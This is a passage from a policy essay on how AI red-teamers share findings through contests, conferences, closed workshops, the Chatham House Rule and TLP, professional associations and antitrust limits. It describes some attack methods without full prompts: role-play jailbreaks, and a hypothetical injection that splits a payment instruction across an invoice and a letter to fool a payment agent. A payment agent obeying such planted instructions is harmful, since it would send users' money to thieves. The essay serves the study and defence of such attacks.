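Anonymity protected the companies but made the results less useful to everyone else. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* named all eight developers, but according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not show which company's model produced each reply. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had added extra safeguards. Red-teamers could learn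 that role-play and storytelling often worked, but not which companies' defences had withstood these techniques.

The 2024 contest targeted only OLMo, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, was willing to have the model's flaws examined in public. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes. CSET (2024) observed that contestants in 2023 had looked for single prompts that worked, whereas in 2024 they had to show that a failure was statistically likely. The organisers logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could make an attack look more effective by leaving out the failed attempts.

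This contest also offers some evidence that red-teamers learn in person what written instructions fail to teach. Contestants had a rubric for judging whether a flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the model's documentation, but one security engineer kept submitting single jailbreaks, which the judges considered too weak. The judges introduced prizes of $50 for an interesting prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure, and later stopped paying the $50 prize for jailbreaks. After several conversations with them, the engineer learned to produce the stronger evidence and won $2,350 in all. This is a single case reported by the judges, but McGregor and colleagues concluded that the event would not have succeeded without people on hand to talk contestants through such problems.

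Another contestant got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it false, and the institute changed the documentation to rule out that use. Anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what the contest achieved, which is seldom possible after a confidential test.

Governments have run contests too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a pilot in autumn 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The pilot enrolled 457 people online to attack three models by trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers then met at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, to attack office software from four owners. The written account doesn't name the owners or the US government partner that helped run the exercise. It explains how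 the organisers set up the tests but not how often the attacks worked, because it leaves the findings to the conference presentation.

Data & Society found that at public events people learn about AI's failures but can judge only systems that companies have already built.

### Conferences for researchers and practitioners

Research conferences leave the most durable record. Majumdar and colleagues published their case for broader red-teaming in the proceedings of CAMLIS 2025, so critics who did not attend can read and answer it. But authors can include only what their employers let them publish, and a paper passes on little tacit skill. Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026) announced a new annual meeting that brings academics together with industry practitioners, whose experience often goes unpublished.

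Practitioners have also started their own conferences. [un]prompted, a conference on AI security, drew more than 700 people to San Francisco in March 2026 and more than 1,500 online, according to wkandek (2026), who attended. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described there how he used Claude Code to find 22 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The kernel's code is public, so a speaker can describe a flaw in detail once a fix exists. A red-teamer who had attacked an unreleased model would have had to be much vaguer.

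The organisers put the talks' content online, but they did not see talks as the event's only purpose. Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, reports that Gadi Evron opened the event by arguing that most security conferences are bad at creating the informal connections between peers that matter most.

Offensive AI Con, first held near San Diego in October 2025, goes further by admitting only invited guests and not recording the talks. Aitel (2025) wrote in *Offensive AI Con* that people listened more closely because they could not watch the talks later. At the opening party, someone told the DJ to turn down the music because guests were trying to hold dozens of small meetings. Not recording the talks may make speakers more candid, but it also means that people who were not invited learn almost nothing.

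Neither event is only for AI red-teamers. Offensive AI Con's *Call for Speakers* describes a conference about using AI to attack computer systems and to find and patch their flaws. That work overlaps with attacking AI but is a different job. [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* is open to everyone from threat hunters to people who work on national policy. A red-teamer who tests chatbots for psychological harm might find few colleagues at either event.

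### Closed workshops

Small workshops can bring together people who would not discuss their work in front of an audience. After its December 2024 workshop, CSET published practical suggestions without attributing them to anyone. One was to test a model with and without its safeguards to see how much difference they made. Another was to measure how far a tester had to change a prompt to get past the safeguards of a newer version. Other teams can try both ideas without knowing who proposed them, but they cannot tell whether a participant had already used either method successfully.

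Leaving out names does not always hide the speaker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises a workshop with speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere. It lists the panellists but attributes most remarks to "one panelist" or "another panelist". One member of the three-person industry panel presented PyRIT, a testing tool made by Microsoft, and only one of the three worked there, so readers can work out who was speaking. This did no harm, because the university had not promised anonymity, but a speaker who relied on such a summary to conceal a client could expose that client.

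Government institutes met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the network's ten members are nine countries and the European Union, and companies and technical organisations also sent representatives to the meeting. The network published its conclusions in February 2026.

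Its members agreed on eight points, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should state their objectives before testing, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider different languages and cultures. These principles are sensible, but general enough for a company to endorse without revealing anything about its models. The members left five questions open, including how flexible report templates should be and what information evaluators should share. NIST says the discussions concerned automated evaluations, so the consensus covers only part of what human red-teamers do.

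### The Chatham House Rule and the Traffic Light Protocol

Organisers of closed meetings often adopt the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else attended. The rule lets an employee criticise her industry without being publicly named. It does not keep the information secret, so if she explains a jailbreak, a listener may describe it in public as long as he does not identify her or anyone else at the meeting.

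The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) controls how far the information travels. The person who shares it chooses one of five labels, which FIRST, an association of security incident teams, defines:

- **TLP:RED:** only the individuals who receive it directly, such as the people in the room, may have it.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** recipients may tell colleagues in their own organisation who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER:** they may also tell their organisation's clients who need to know, for instance to protect themselves.
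- **TLP:GREEN:** they may share it within their professional community, but not on public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR:** they may share it with anyone.

A red-teamer might label a working malicious invoice TLP:RED and a general warning about invoice agents TLP:GREEN. A meeting can use both TLP labels, which limit where the information goes, and the Chatham House Rule, which protects the speaker's identity.

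Neither the Chatham House Rule nor the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) releases a speaker from an NDA. Both govern what listeners may do with information, whereas the NDA governs whether the speaker may share it at all. If she describes a confidential jailbreak to 12 people under TLP:RED, she has still disclosed it. The Chatham House Rule may make it harder for the developer to find out who spoke, but it does not make the disclosure lawful. She also cannot authorize a disclosure by choosing a more permissive TLP label for information that belongs to someone else.

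A developer could combine the systems with a contract. For example, an NDA might allow testers to describe flaws that have been fixed to members of a named group, under the label TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The NDA would permit the disclosure, and the label would limit how far listeners could share it.

### From a confidential report to a permitted talk

Suppose a red-teamer tests a payment agent for an invented company, Norwick. The agent's safeguards nearly always catch a single invoice that asks it to send money to a new account, but she finds that the agent is much easier to fool when she splits the instruction between an invoice and a separate letter. Other testers would benefit from knowing this, and Norwick has since fixed the flaw.

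Her NDA covers all her findings. She prepares a version of the report that she hopes Norwick will let her present:

| | Confidential report | Proposed talk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Norwick | "A company that sells payment agents" |
| Date | 4 to 8 May, shortly before release | Left out |
| Prompt | Full text of each invoice and letter | Left out |
| Threat model | A thief who can send documents but cannot log in | The same |
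| Procedure | 50 pairs of documents and 50 single invoices, with ten attempts for each | The same |
| Result | 120 of 500 attempts succeeded with pairs, and 5 of 500 with single invoices | "About a quarter with pairs, and almost none with single invoices" |
| Lesson | Test instructions that are spread over several documents | The same |

Removing the company's name is not enough to hide its identity. If the talk gave the date, someone could compare it with public release announcements and guess the company. If only two companies sold payment agents, the audience could narrow it to those two without a date, so she might have to say "an agent that handles documents" instead. Each such change protects the client better but gives other testers less information about when the lesson applies.

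She then needs consent, because the cleaned-up version still contains findings that her NDA covers. If she works for a testing company, she may need her employer's permission as well as Norwick's. She sends them her slides and notes. Norwick objects to a sentence saying that its safeguard read each document separately, because it reveals part of the internal design. She changes the sentence to say that the safeguard missed instructions split across two documents, and Norwick approves the final text in writing.

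They also agree that she will neither confirm nor deny any guesses from the audience about the company's name, for the same reason that METR's staff decline all questions about access to new models.

The talk can still change how other people test, since a listener could add pairs of documents to her own procedure that week. But she cannot check the claim, because she cannot repeat the attack without the prompts. Without the date, she cannot tell whether it worked on a recent model or one that nobody uses any more. She also cannot ask Norwick whether the fix worked. If a second speaker describes a similar flaw, the listener will not know whether two companies had the same weakness or two people tested the same product.

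A trusted outsider could read the full report under an NDA and confirm that the talk described it fairly. This would give listeners more confidence, though they would rely on the outsider's judgement instead of their own.

If Norwick agrees, a better solution is to reproduce the weakness on an open-weight model with made-up documents. The red-teamer could then publish the prompts she used on it, and anyone could test whether splitting an instruction makes an attack more likely to succeed. A success would show that the weakness was real, but it would not prove what had happened at Norwick. She could also attack the practice system live and explain each choice as she made it. The audience might learn something she would not have thought to put on a slide, as visitors to the laser laboratories did when they noticed where the capacitor was.

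### Who speaks and who gets into the room

Consent affects which talks people hear as well as what the talks contain. Suppose red-teamers have 100 findings worth presenting, and developers fixed 50 of them within weeks but left the other 50 for months. If employers approve 20 talks about quick fixes and two about slow ones, about 91% of the talks will describe a quick fix, although only half the findings had one. The audience would leave with too favourable an impression of the industry even if every speaker were honest.

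Companies can have some influence over even public events. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON contest showed their report to the participating companies and other partners before publication. The authors, who included employees of Cohere and Google, described their analysis as independent, and there is no sign that a company suppressed anything. Still, such reports would be easier to judge if organisers stated what changes reviewers had requested. Conference organisers could also publish how many talks speakers withdrew because an employer or client refused permission.

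Closed meetings also favour people who already have contacts. Aitel enjoyed Offensive AI Con but worried that the growing number of invitation-only events would shut out people who are under-represented or not yet established. Collins found that almost all the links through which British physicists learned to build the laser relied on earlier dealings or some kind of acquaintance, and one link in North America began because someone had been best man at a wedding. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help people who had something to offer in return, as did the steelmakers von Hippel studied. A newcomer to red-teaming has little to trade, and a freelancer may have plenty but be barred by an NDA from revealing it.

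Opening every meeting to everyone would not solve this, because some companies would send nobody or say nothing. Experts also have limited time. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and requests to speak halted his development work for that year.

Organisers can keep a meeting small without choosing attendees through personal contacts. The 30 red-teamers at the 2024 CAMLIS exercise qualified through the NIST pilot, which any adult living in the United States could enter. A closed workshop could fill some of its seats through a similar open contest and pay the winners' travel costs.

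## Which kind of organisation could bring red-teamers together

A closed workshop needs someone to choose who attends, find money for travel and deal with speakers' employers. Volunteers can do this for one event, but sharing case studies year after year takes a standing organisation. As of December 2026, there appears to be no dedicated association of AI red-teamers from rival companies. AI Village, the community behind the DEF CON contests, probably comes closest, but it mainly runs events.

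Red-teamers could join or copy one of five kinds of body that already bring organisations together.

| Form and example | Who belongs | Who pays | What members may tell one another | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club of developers: Frontier Model Forum | Six large companies | Mainly the companies | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, under a private agreement | The six companies |
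| Association of practitioners: Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) | Individuals, whoever employs them | Companies and individuals | What their employers allow | Its own board |
| Association of evaluators: AI Evaluator Forum | Independent evaluation organisations | Unclear | What their contracts with developers allow | The evaluators |
| Forum of response teams: FIRST | Security teams from companies, governments and universities | Members, conference guests and sponsors | Details of flaws and attacks, often under TLP labels | Member teams, which elect its board |
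| Public convener: NIST AI Consortium | Organisations that sign a research agreement | The US government, with members contributing expertise | What the agreement allows | The US government |

### The developers' club

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must be able to develop or deploy the most capable models at scale, have a track record on safety and intend to contribute. Freelance red-teamers and testing companies without their own models therefore cannot join. Each member company has one seat on the board, and most board members work in policy or public affairs.

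The Frontier Model Forum's main achievement is a contract, signed by its members in March 2025, that lets rivals share jailbreaks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include red-team exercises. An engineer could therefore add a rival's jailbreak to her own team's tests, but could not use it to make her company's product more attractive to customers.

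The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, and had drawn on shared information to write guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives the number of jailbreaks exchanged or how quickly the companies fixed them, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own assessment of how well the agreement works.

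The Frontier Model Forum has published less about red-teaming itself. Its first issue brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, appeared in October 2023. The Forum's *Publications* lists 17 more by the end of July 2026. None has red-teaming in its title, although several cover related subjects such as testing in many languages.

The Forum's membership is also narrow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI and all smaller companies are not members. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

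Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the authority is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the three companies intend to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The authority might write standards for red-teaming, but there is no sign yet that red-teamers would vote on them.

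### The precedent from trust and safety

Like AI red-teamers, trust and safety workers, who write and enforce the rules for online posts, work for rival companies and often cannot discuss what they see. They have had a professional association, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), since 2020. TSPA's *Founding Supporters* describes how a group of companies launched the association by committing three years of funding.

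People join the Trust & Safety Professional Association independently of their employers. The association's *Become A Member* excludes people whose main job is sales, marketing or business development, and people who have moved to another field. Students may join, and so may academics and civil society workers whose work directly concerns trust and safety. A red-teamers' association with a similar rule would exclude a testing company's sales staff. It would admit a lawyer who breaks models in her spare time if it counted unpaid testing as practice.

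More than 800 people from platforms, regulators, service companies and civil society attended TSPA's second TrustCon conference, according to KPMG's *Highlights from TrustCon 2023*, and TSPA held its fifth in 2026. This shows that people in a confidential occupation will join an association and keep coming to its meetings.

It has not persuaded companies to let them speak freely. Khan's *Defragging Trust & Safety* (2025) previewed a TrustCon discussion about teams that still often worked in isolation and could not share information about common threats. The Tech Coalition's *Building child safety capacity, together* (2026) describes a separate industry-only meeting held alongside TrustCon that year. An association of red-teamers should expect the same division, with an open conference for general lessons and closed meetings for current cases.

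### Evaluators and response teams

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the public launch of the network behind the AEF-1 standard, with speakers in San Diego from METR, SecureBio, RAND and other organisations. SecureBio's use of the standard is the best evidence so far that it affects real assessments. The network is for independent organisations, so a developer's in-house red team would not fit, and a freelancer might not either.

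Security teams founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, in 1990, after self-spreading programs had disrupted computer networks and the teams had struggled to coordinate their response. It now has several hundred member teams around the world. A new team needs existing members to sponsor it, and a sponsor usually visits to check how it handles confidential information. Some individuals can join without belonging to a member team.

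FIRST has the strongest evidence that its standards are used. Besides TLP, it maintains CVSS, the scoring system that security companies and public catalogues use worldwide to rate software flaws. It has also published guidelines for disclosing a flaw that affects several companies. However, its members mostly respond to attacks instead of carrying them out, so a FIRST group for AI red-teamers would suit those who test payment agents better than those who test for psychological harm.

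Even a member-controlled organisation has to obey the government of the country where it is based. In 2019 FIRST, an American non-profit, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of US export restrictions. An international association of AI red-teamers could face similar restrictions, especially since the US and China both treat AI as a matter of national security.

### Public conveners

Governments can bring together companies that would not organise a meeting themselves. NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, founded in 2023, attracted more than 280 organisations, and one of its original working groups dealt with red-teaming. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. None of the six new groups is specifically for red-teaming, but one is drafting standards for testing and another is preparing templates for documenting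 AI systems and tests.

The NIST AI Consortium's rules would hinder a professional community. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, individuals cannot join, and an organisation must name every employee who takes part, even informally. Members may describe the consortium publicly only in a paragraph NIST wrote. The consortium's new groups were due to begin work in earnest in August 2026, so it is too early to judge what they produce.

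The international network of government AI institutes is more outward-looking. It publishes its guidance, and it met industry and civil society groups in Seoul in 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). But it too has changed direction, and has renamed itself from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). If red-teamers relied on a public body to bring them together, a change of government might alter the agenda.

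### The engineers who would not bid against each other

Any body that brings rivals together has to consider antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. Brundage and colleagues added an appendix on the subject to their 2020 report because companies that cooperate for a good purpose can still break the law. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", examining how each agreement affects competition in the particular business involved. Courts have consistently refused to excuse anticompetitive agreements on the ground that they make the public safer.

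The leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), concerned a professional association with about 69,000 members. Its code of ethics forbade them to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation and only then discuss the fee. If they could not agree, the client could approach another engineer, but could not compare the two prices before choosing.

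The government sued in 1972. The society admitted that it had the rule, but argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the antitrust laws, and called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on that policy. The society could no longer enforce its rule, but the Court accepted that a professional code could properly deal with deception.

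An association of red-teamers could therefore ban its members from exaggerating their success rates, but banning them from undercutting one another's fees would be risky, even if cheap tests missed dangerous flaws.

The association would also have to be careful about how it opposed broad NDAs. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, and rejected their argument that the refusal protected patients. If red-teamers agreed to refuse work from any developer with a broad NDA, a court might object for similar reasons. The association would run less risk if it published a model contract and let each member decide whether to use it.

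### What rivals can safely discuss

The law allows some useful cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that US authorities recognise the benefits when competitors share know-how or save money by working together. Authorities weigh these benefits against possible harms, such as higher prices, slower progress or products that are too similar. The table gives a rough guide to how this applies to red-teamers in the US.

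| What members share or agree | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, report headings and training materials | Low | Members can still compete on price and quality |
| A general description of a fixed flaw | Low | It helps others repair their products without revealing business plans |
| A working attack on an unreleased model | Moderate | It may reveal what a rival will soon sell |
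| Fees, bids or salaries | High | Members could use the information to fix prices or pay |
| A joint refusal to accept certain contracts | High | A court may treat it as a boycott |
| A joint delay in releasing products until a flaw is fixed | High | It limits what customers can buy, even if the motive is safety |

A neutral third party, like the one the 2020 proposal suggested for incident reports, can also reduce the antitrust risk. Its staff can remove product plans as well as company names, and its lawyer can approve the agenda and stop a discussion that turns to prices or release dates.

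This precaution does not guarantee that an exchange is legal. US health-care guidelines once protected some surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The authorities withdrew those guidelines in 2023 because they considered them too permissive about sharing information. In a club of six developers, it would also be hard to hide which company had supplied a report.

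Fear of the law may prevent more sharing than the law itself does. Just Security reports that AI companies' lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies. Its writers helped develop legislation on the subject, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious. But they also quote the Forum's director, who testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its replies.

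Antitrust concerns may also explain why a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that such concerns may discourage joint work on unreleased models, although a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the limit just as well.

Official guidance would help, but US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. They were still asking for comments on a replacement in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

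AI companies have since made the subject more contentious by seeking an exemption that would let them agree to slow development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a private suit that accuses the four companies of having already coordinated a slowdown. Official guidance would not prevent such private suits.

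Red-teamers who want to exchange methods need far less than an antitrust exemption for a slowdown in AI development. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption even for a slowdown, but many thought guidance would be useful. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under current law.

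Congress has a narrower option in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that senators from both parties introduced in July. It would protect exchanges of information about specified dangers, including help with biological weapons and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone relying on this protection would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost solely to exchange information about those dangers. The section on exchanging information would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information.

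A jailbreak that elicited instructions for a biological weapon would probably qualify for protection under the bill, but the flaw in the invoice agent probably would not. The bill changes only antitrust law, so a red-teamer would still need permission under her NDA.

### A flaw that every member has

Suppose the red-teamer who tested Norwick's payment agent belongs to a body whose other members all have agents with the same weakness. This time Norwick has not fixed the flaw, and its NDA covers everything she found. She would break her contract by warning the other members, but if she says nothing, criminals may discover the flaw and use it against those members.

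In a club like the Frontier Model Forum, Norwick would be the member. It controls the information, so it could warn the other members. But sharing under the Forum's agreement is voluntary. Norwick might prefer to repair its own agent first, and the red-teamer could only urge it to warn them.

In an association like TSPA, she would be a member as an individual and might meet the people who need the warning. The association could not release her from a contract with Norwick, but it could pay for a lawyer to tell her what the contract allows and whether a whistleblower law applies. This would help a freelancer who could not afford a lawyer.

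Norwick's security team could quickly send the warning to other teams through FIRST under TLP:AMBER, but Norwick would again have to agree. A public body could warn companies with more authority than she could, but she would need permission or the protection of a whistleblower law to report the flaw to it. The NIST consortium is for research and standards, so it would be a poor place to send an urgent report.

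Evaluators would have the best chance of avoiding the dilemma, because they negotiate contracts before they begin work. Each member of the AI Evaluator Forum could ask for a clause allowing it to warn other affected developers. For example, the clause might give Norwick 14 days to warn them itself, after which the evaluator could send CERT/CC a short description of the flaw. The evaluator would not have to reveal the malicious documents.

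None of the five bodies can solve the problem once a red-teamer has signed an NDA without a clause allowing her to warn others about flaws that affect them. An association would do better to offer standard wording for that clause and an agreed recipient for warnings, such as CERT/CC or a future clearing house, than to require members to report any flaw that affects other members. Such a requirement would force her to break either the association's code or her contract.

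### Who should pay

The companies whose products red-teamers attack also have most of the money that could fund an association. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. An association charging individuals $150 a year would need 20,000 members to raise $3 million, probably far more people than do this work professionally. With 1,000 members it would raise $150,000, enough for one or two employees but not for a large conference and a secure reporting system.

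Company funding gives companies a way to punish criticism, though it does not necessarily make a body timid. TSPA's founding companies reduced this danger by committing money for three years, so none could easily stop paying because it disliked a particular talk. Having many funders also helps, because losing a company that supplies 60% of the budget would probably close the association, while losing one that supplies 5% would be only an inconvenience.

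Funders can also gain influence through membership. Companies that support the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) can enrol their trust and safety staff for free, according to its *Annual Corporate Support*. This makes membership easy for employees, but if an association of red-teamers did the same and elected its board, a company that enrolled 300 people could outvote all the freelancers. Limiting how many board members can come from one employer would prevent this.

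Donations avoid some of these problems. METR relies on them, but AI companies also give it free access to their models. A company that pays METR nothing could therefore still put pressure on it by withdrawing access. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that the work of outside evaluators has ended up helping AI companies. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that access doesn't always lead to agreement, but an evaluator that depends on future access still has a reason to be careful about criticising the companies that grant it.

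An intermediary can separate funders from the people they fund, but only while it operates. In 2023 the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists created the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute managed. SecureBio used a grant from the fund to develop a test of whether models can help with laboratory work on viruses. It has also assessed a model from OpenAI, one of the fund's supporters. The grant does not show that SecureBio was biased. However, after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which developers govern, took over the fund and began managing its grants directly.

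Government money would make an association less dependent on companies but more dependent on politicians. NIST's consortium dropped "safety" from its name and added promoting American AI to its aims, which FedScoop described as part of a continuing trend away from safety. A red-teaming association with only public funding might have to cut its work on psychological harm after an election.

The most practical way to fund the association is probably a mix of individual fees, donations and company money, with a low limit on each company's share. Individual members should elect most of the board, and sponsors should have no say over which talks the association accepts. The association should publish its accounts so members can see if it starts to depend on one funder.

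### Small groups and open membership

Small groups can share information that would be too dangerous to share in large ones. Suppose each organisation that receives a working jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If six organisations receive it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If 280 receive it, about the number that joined the original NIST consortium, a leak is almost certain.

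It is also easier to see who contributes in a small group. If each of six companies finds one shared flaw a year and tells the others, each gives one finding and receives five. A seventh company with no red team would receive six and give none. The Forum's requirement that members intend to contribute is therefore reasonable for a group that exchanges working attacks.

But the companies left out of a small group may need help most. Brundage and colleagues hoped that a shared community would give smaller developers better testing than they could afford, and a club of large companies cannot do this if it shares nothing with outsiders. Members of a small group may also become reluctant to criticise each other, and people outside it with different experience cannot point out what they have missed.

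An association can serve both a broad membership and smaller groups within it. An association of red-teamers could open its training, conference and general case studies to anyone who does or studies the work. Small groups could handle current attacks, with their members' employers agreeing in advance what each person may share. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a similar approach for tests of biological risk, dividing information between the public, trusted expert networks and the company.

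The small groups would need a fair way to admit people. Sponsorship by existing members, as in FIRST, helps to keep out careless or dishonest applicants, but it favours insiders, as closed workshops do. A group could reserve some places for contest winners, who would go through the same checks as everyone else, and limit how long any member served.

The small groups might keep all the useful knowledge while other members paid for the organisation. To prevent this, the organisation could require each group to publish a general account of every attack within six months of the flaw being fixed, if contracts allowed it, or explain the delay. A board member from outside the group could check that the explanation was genuine.
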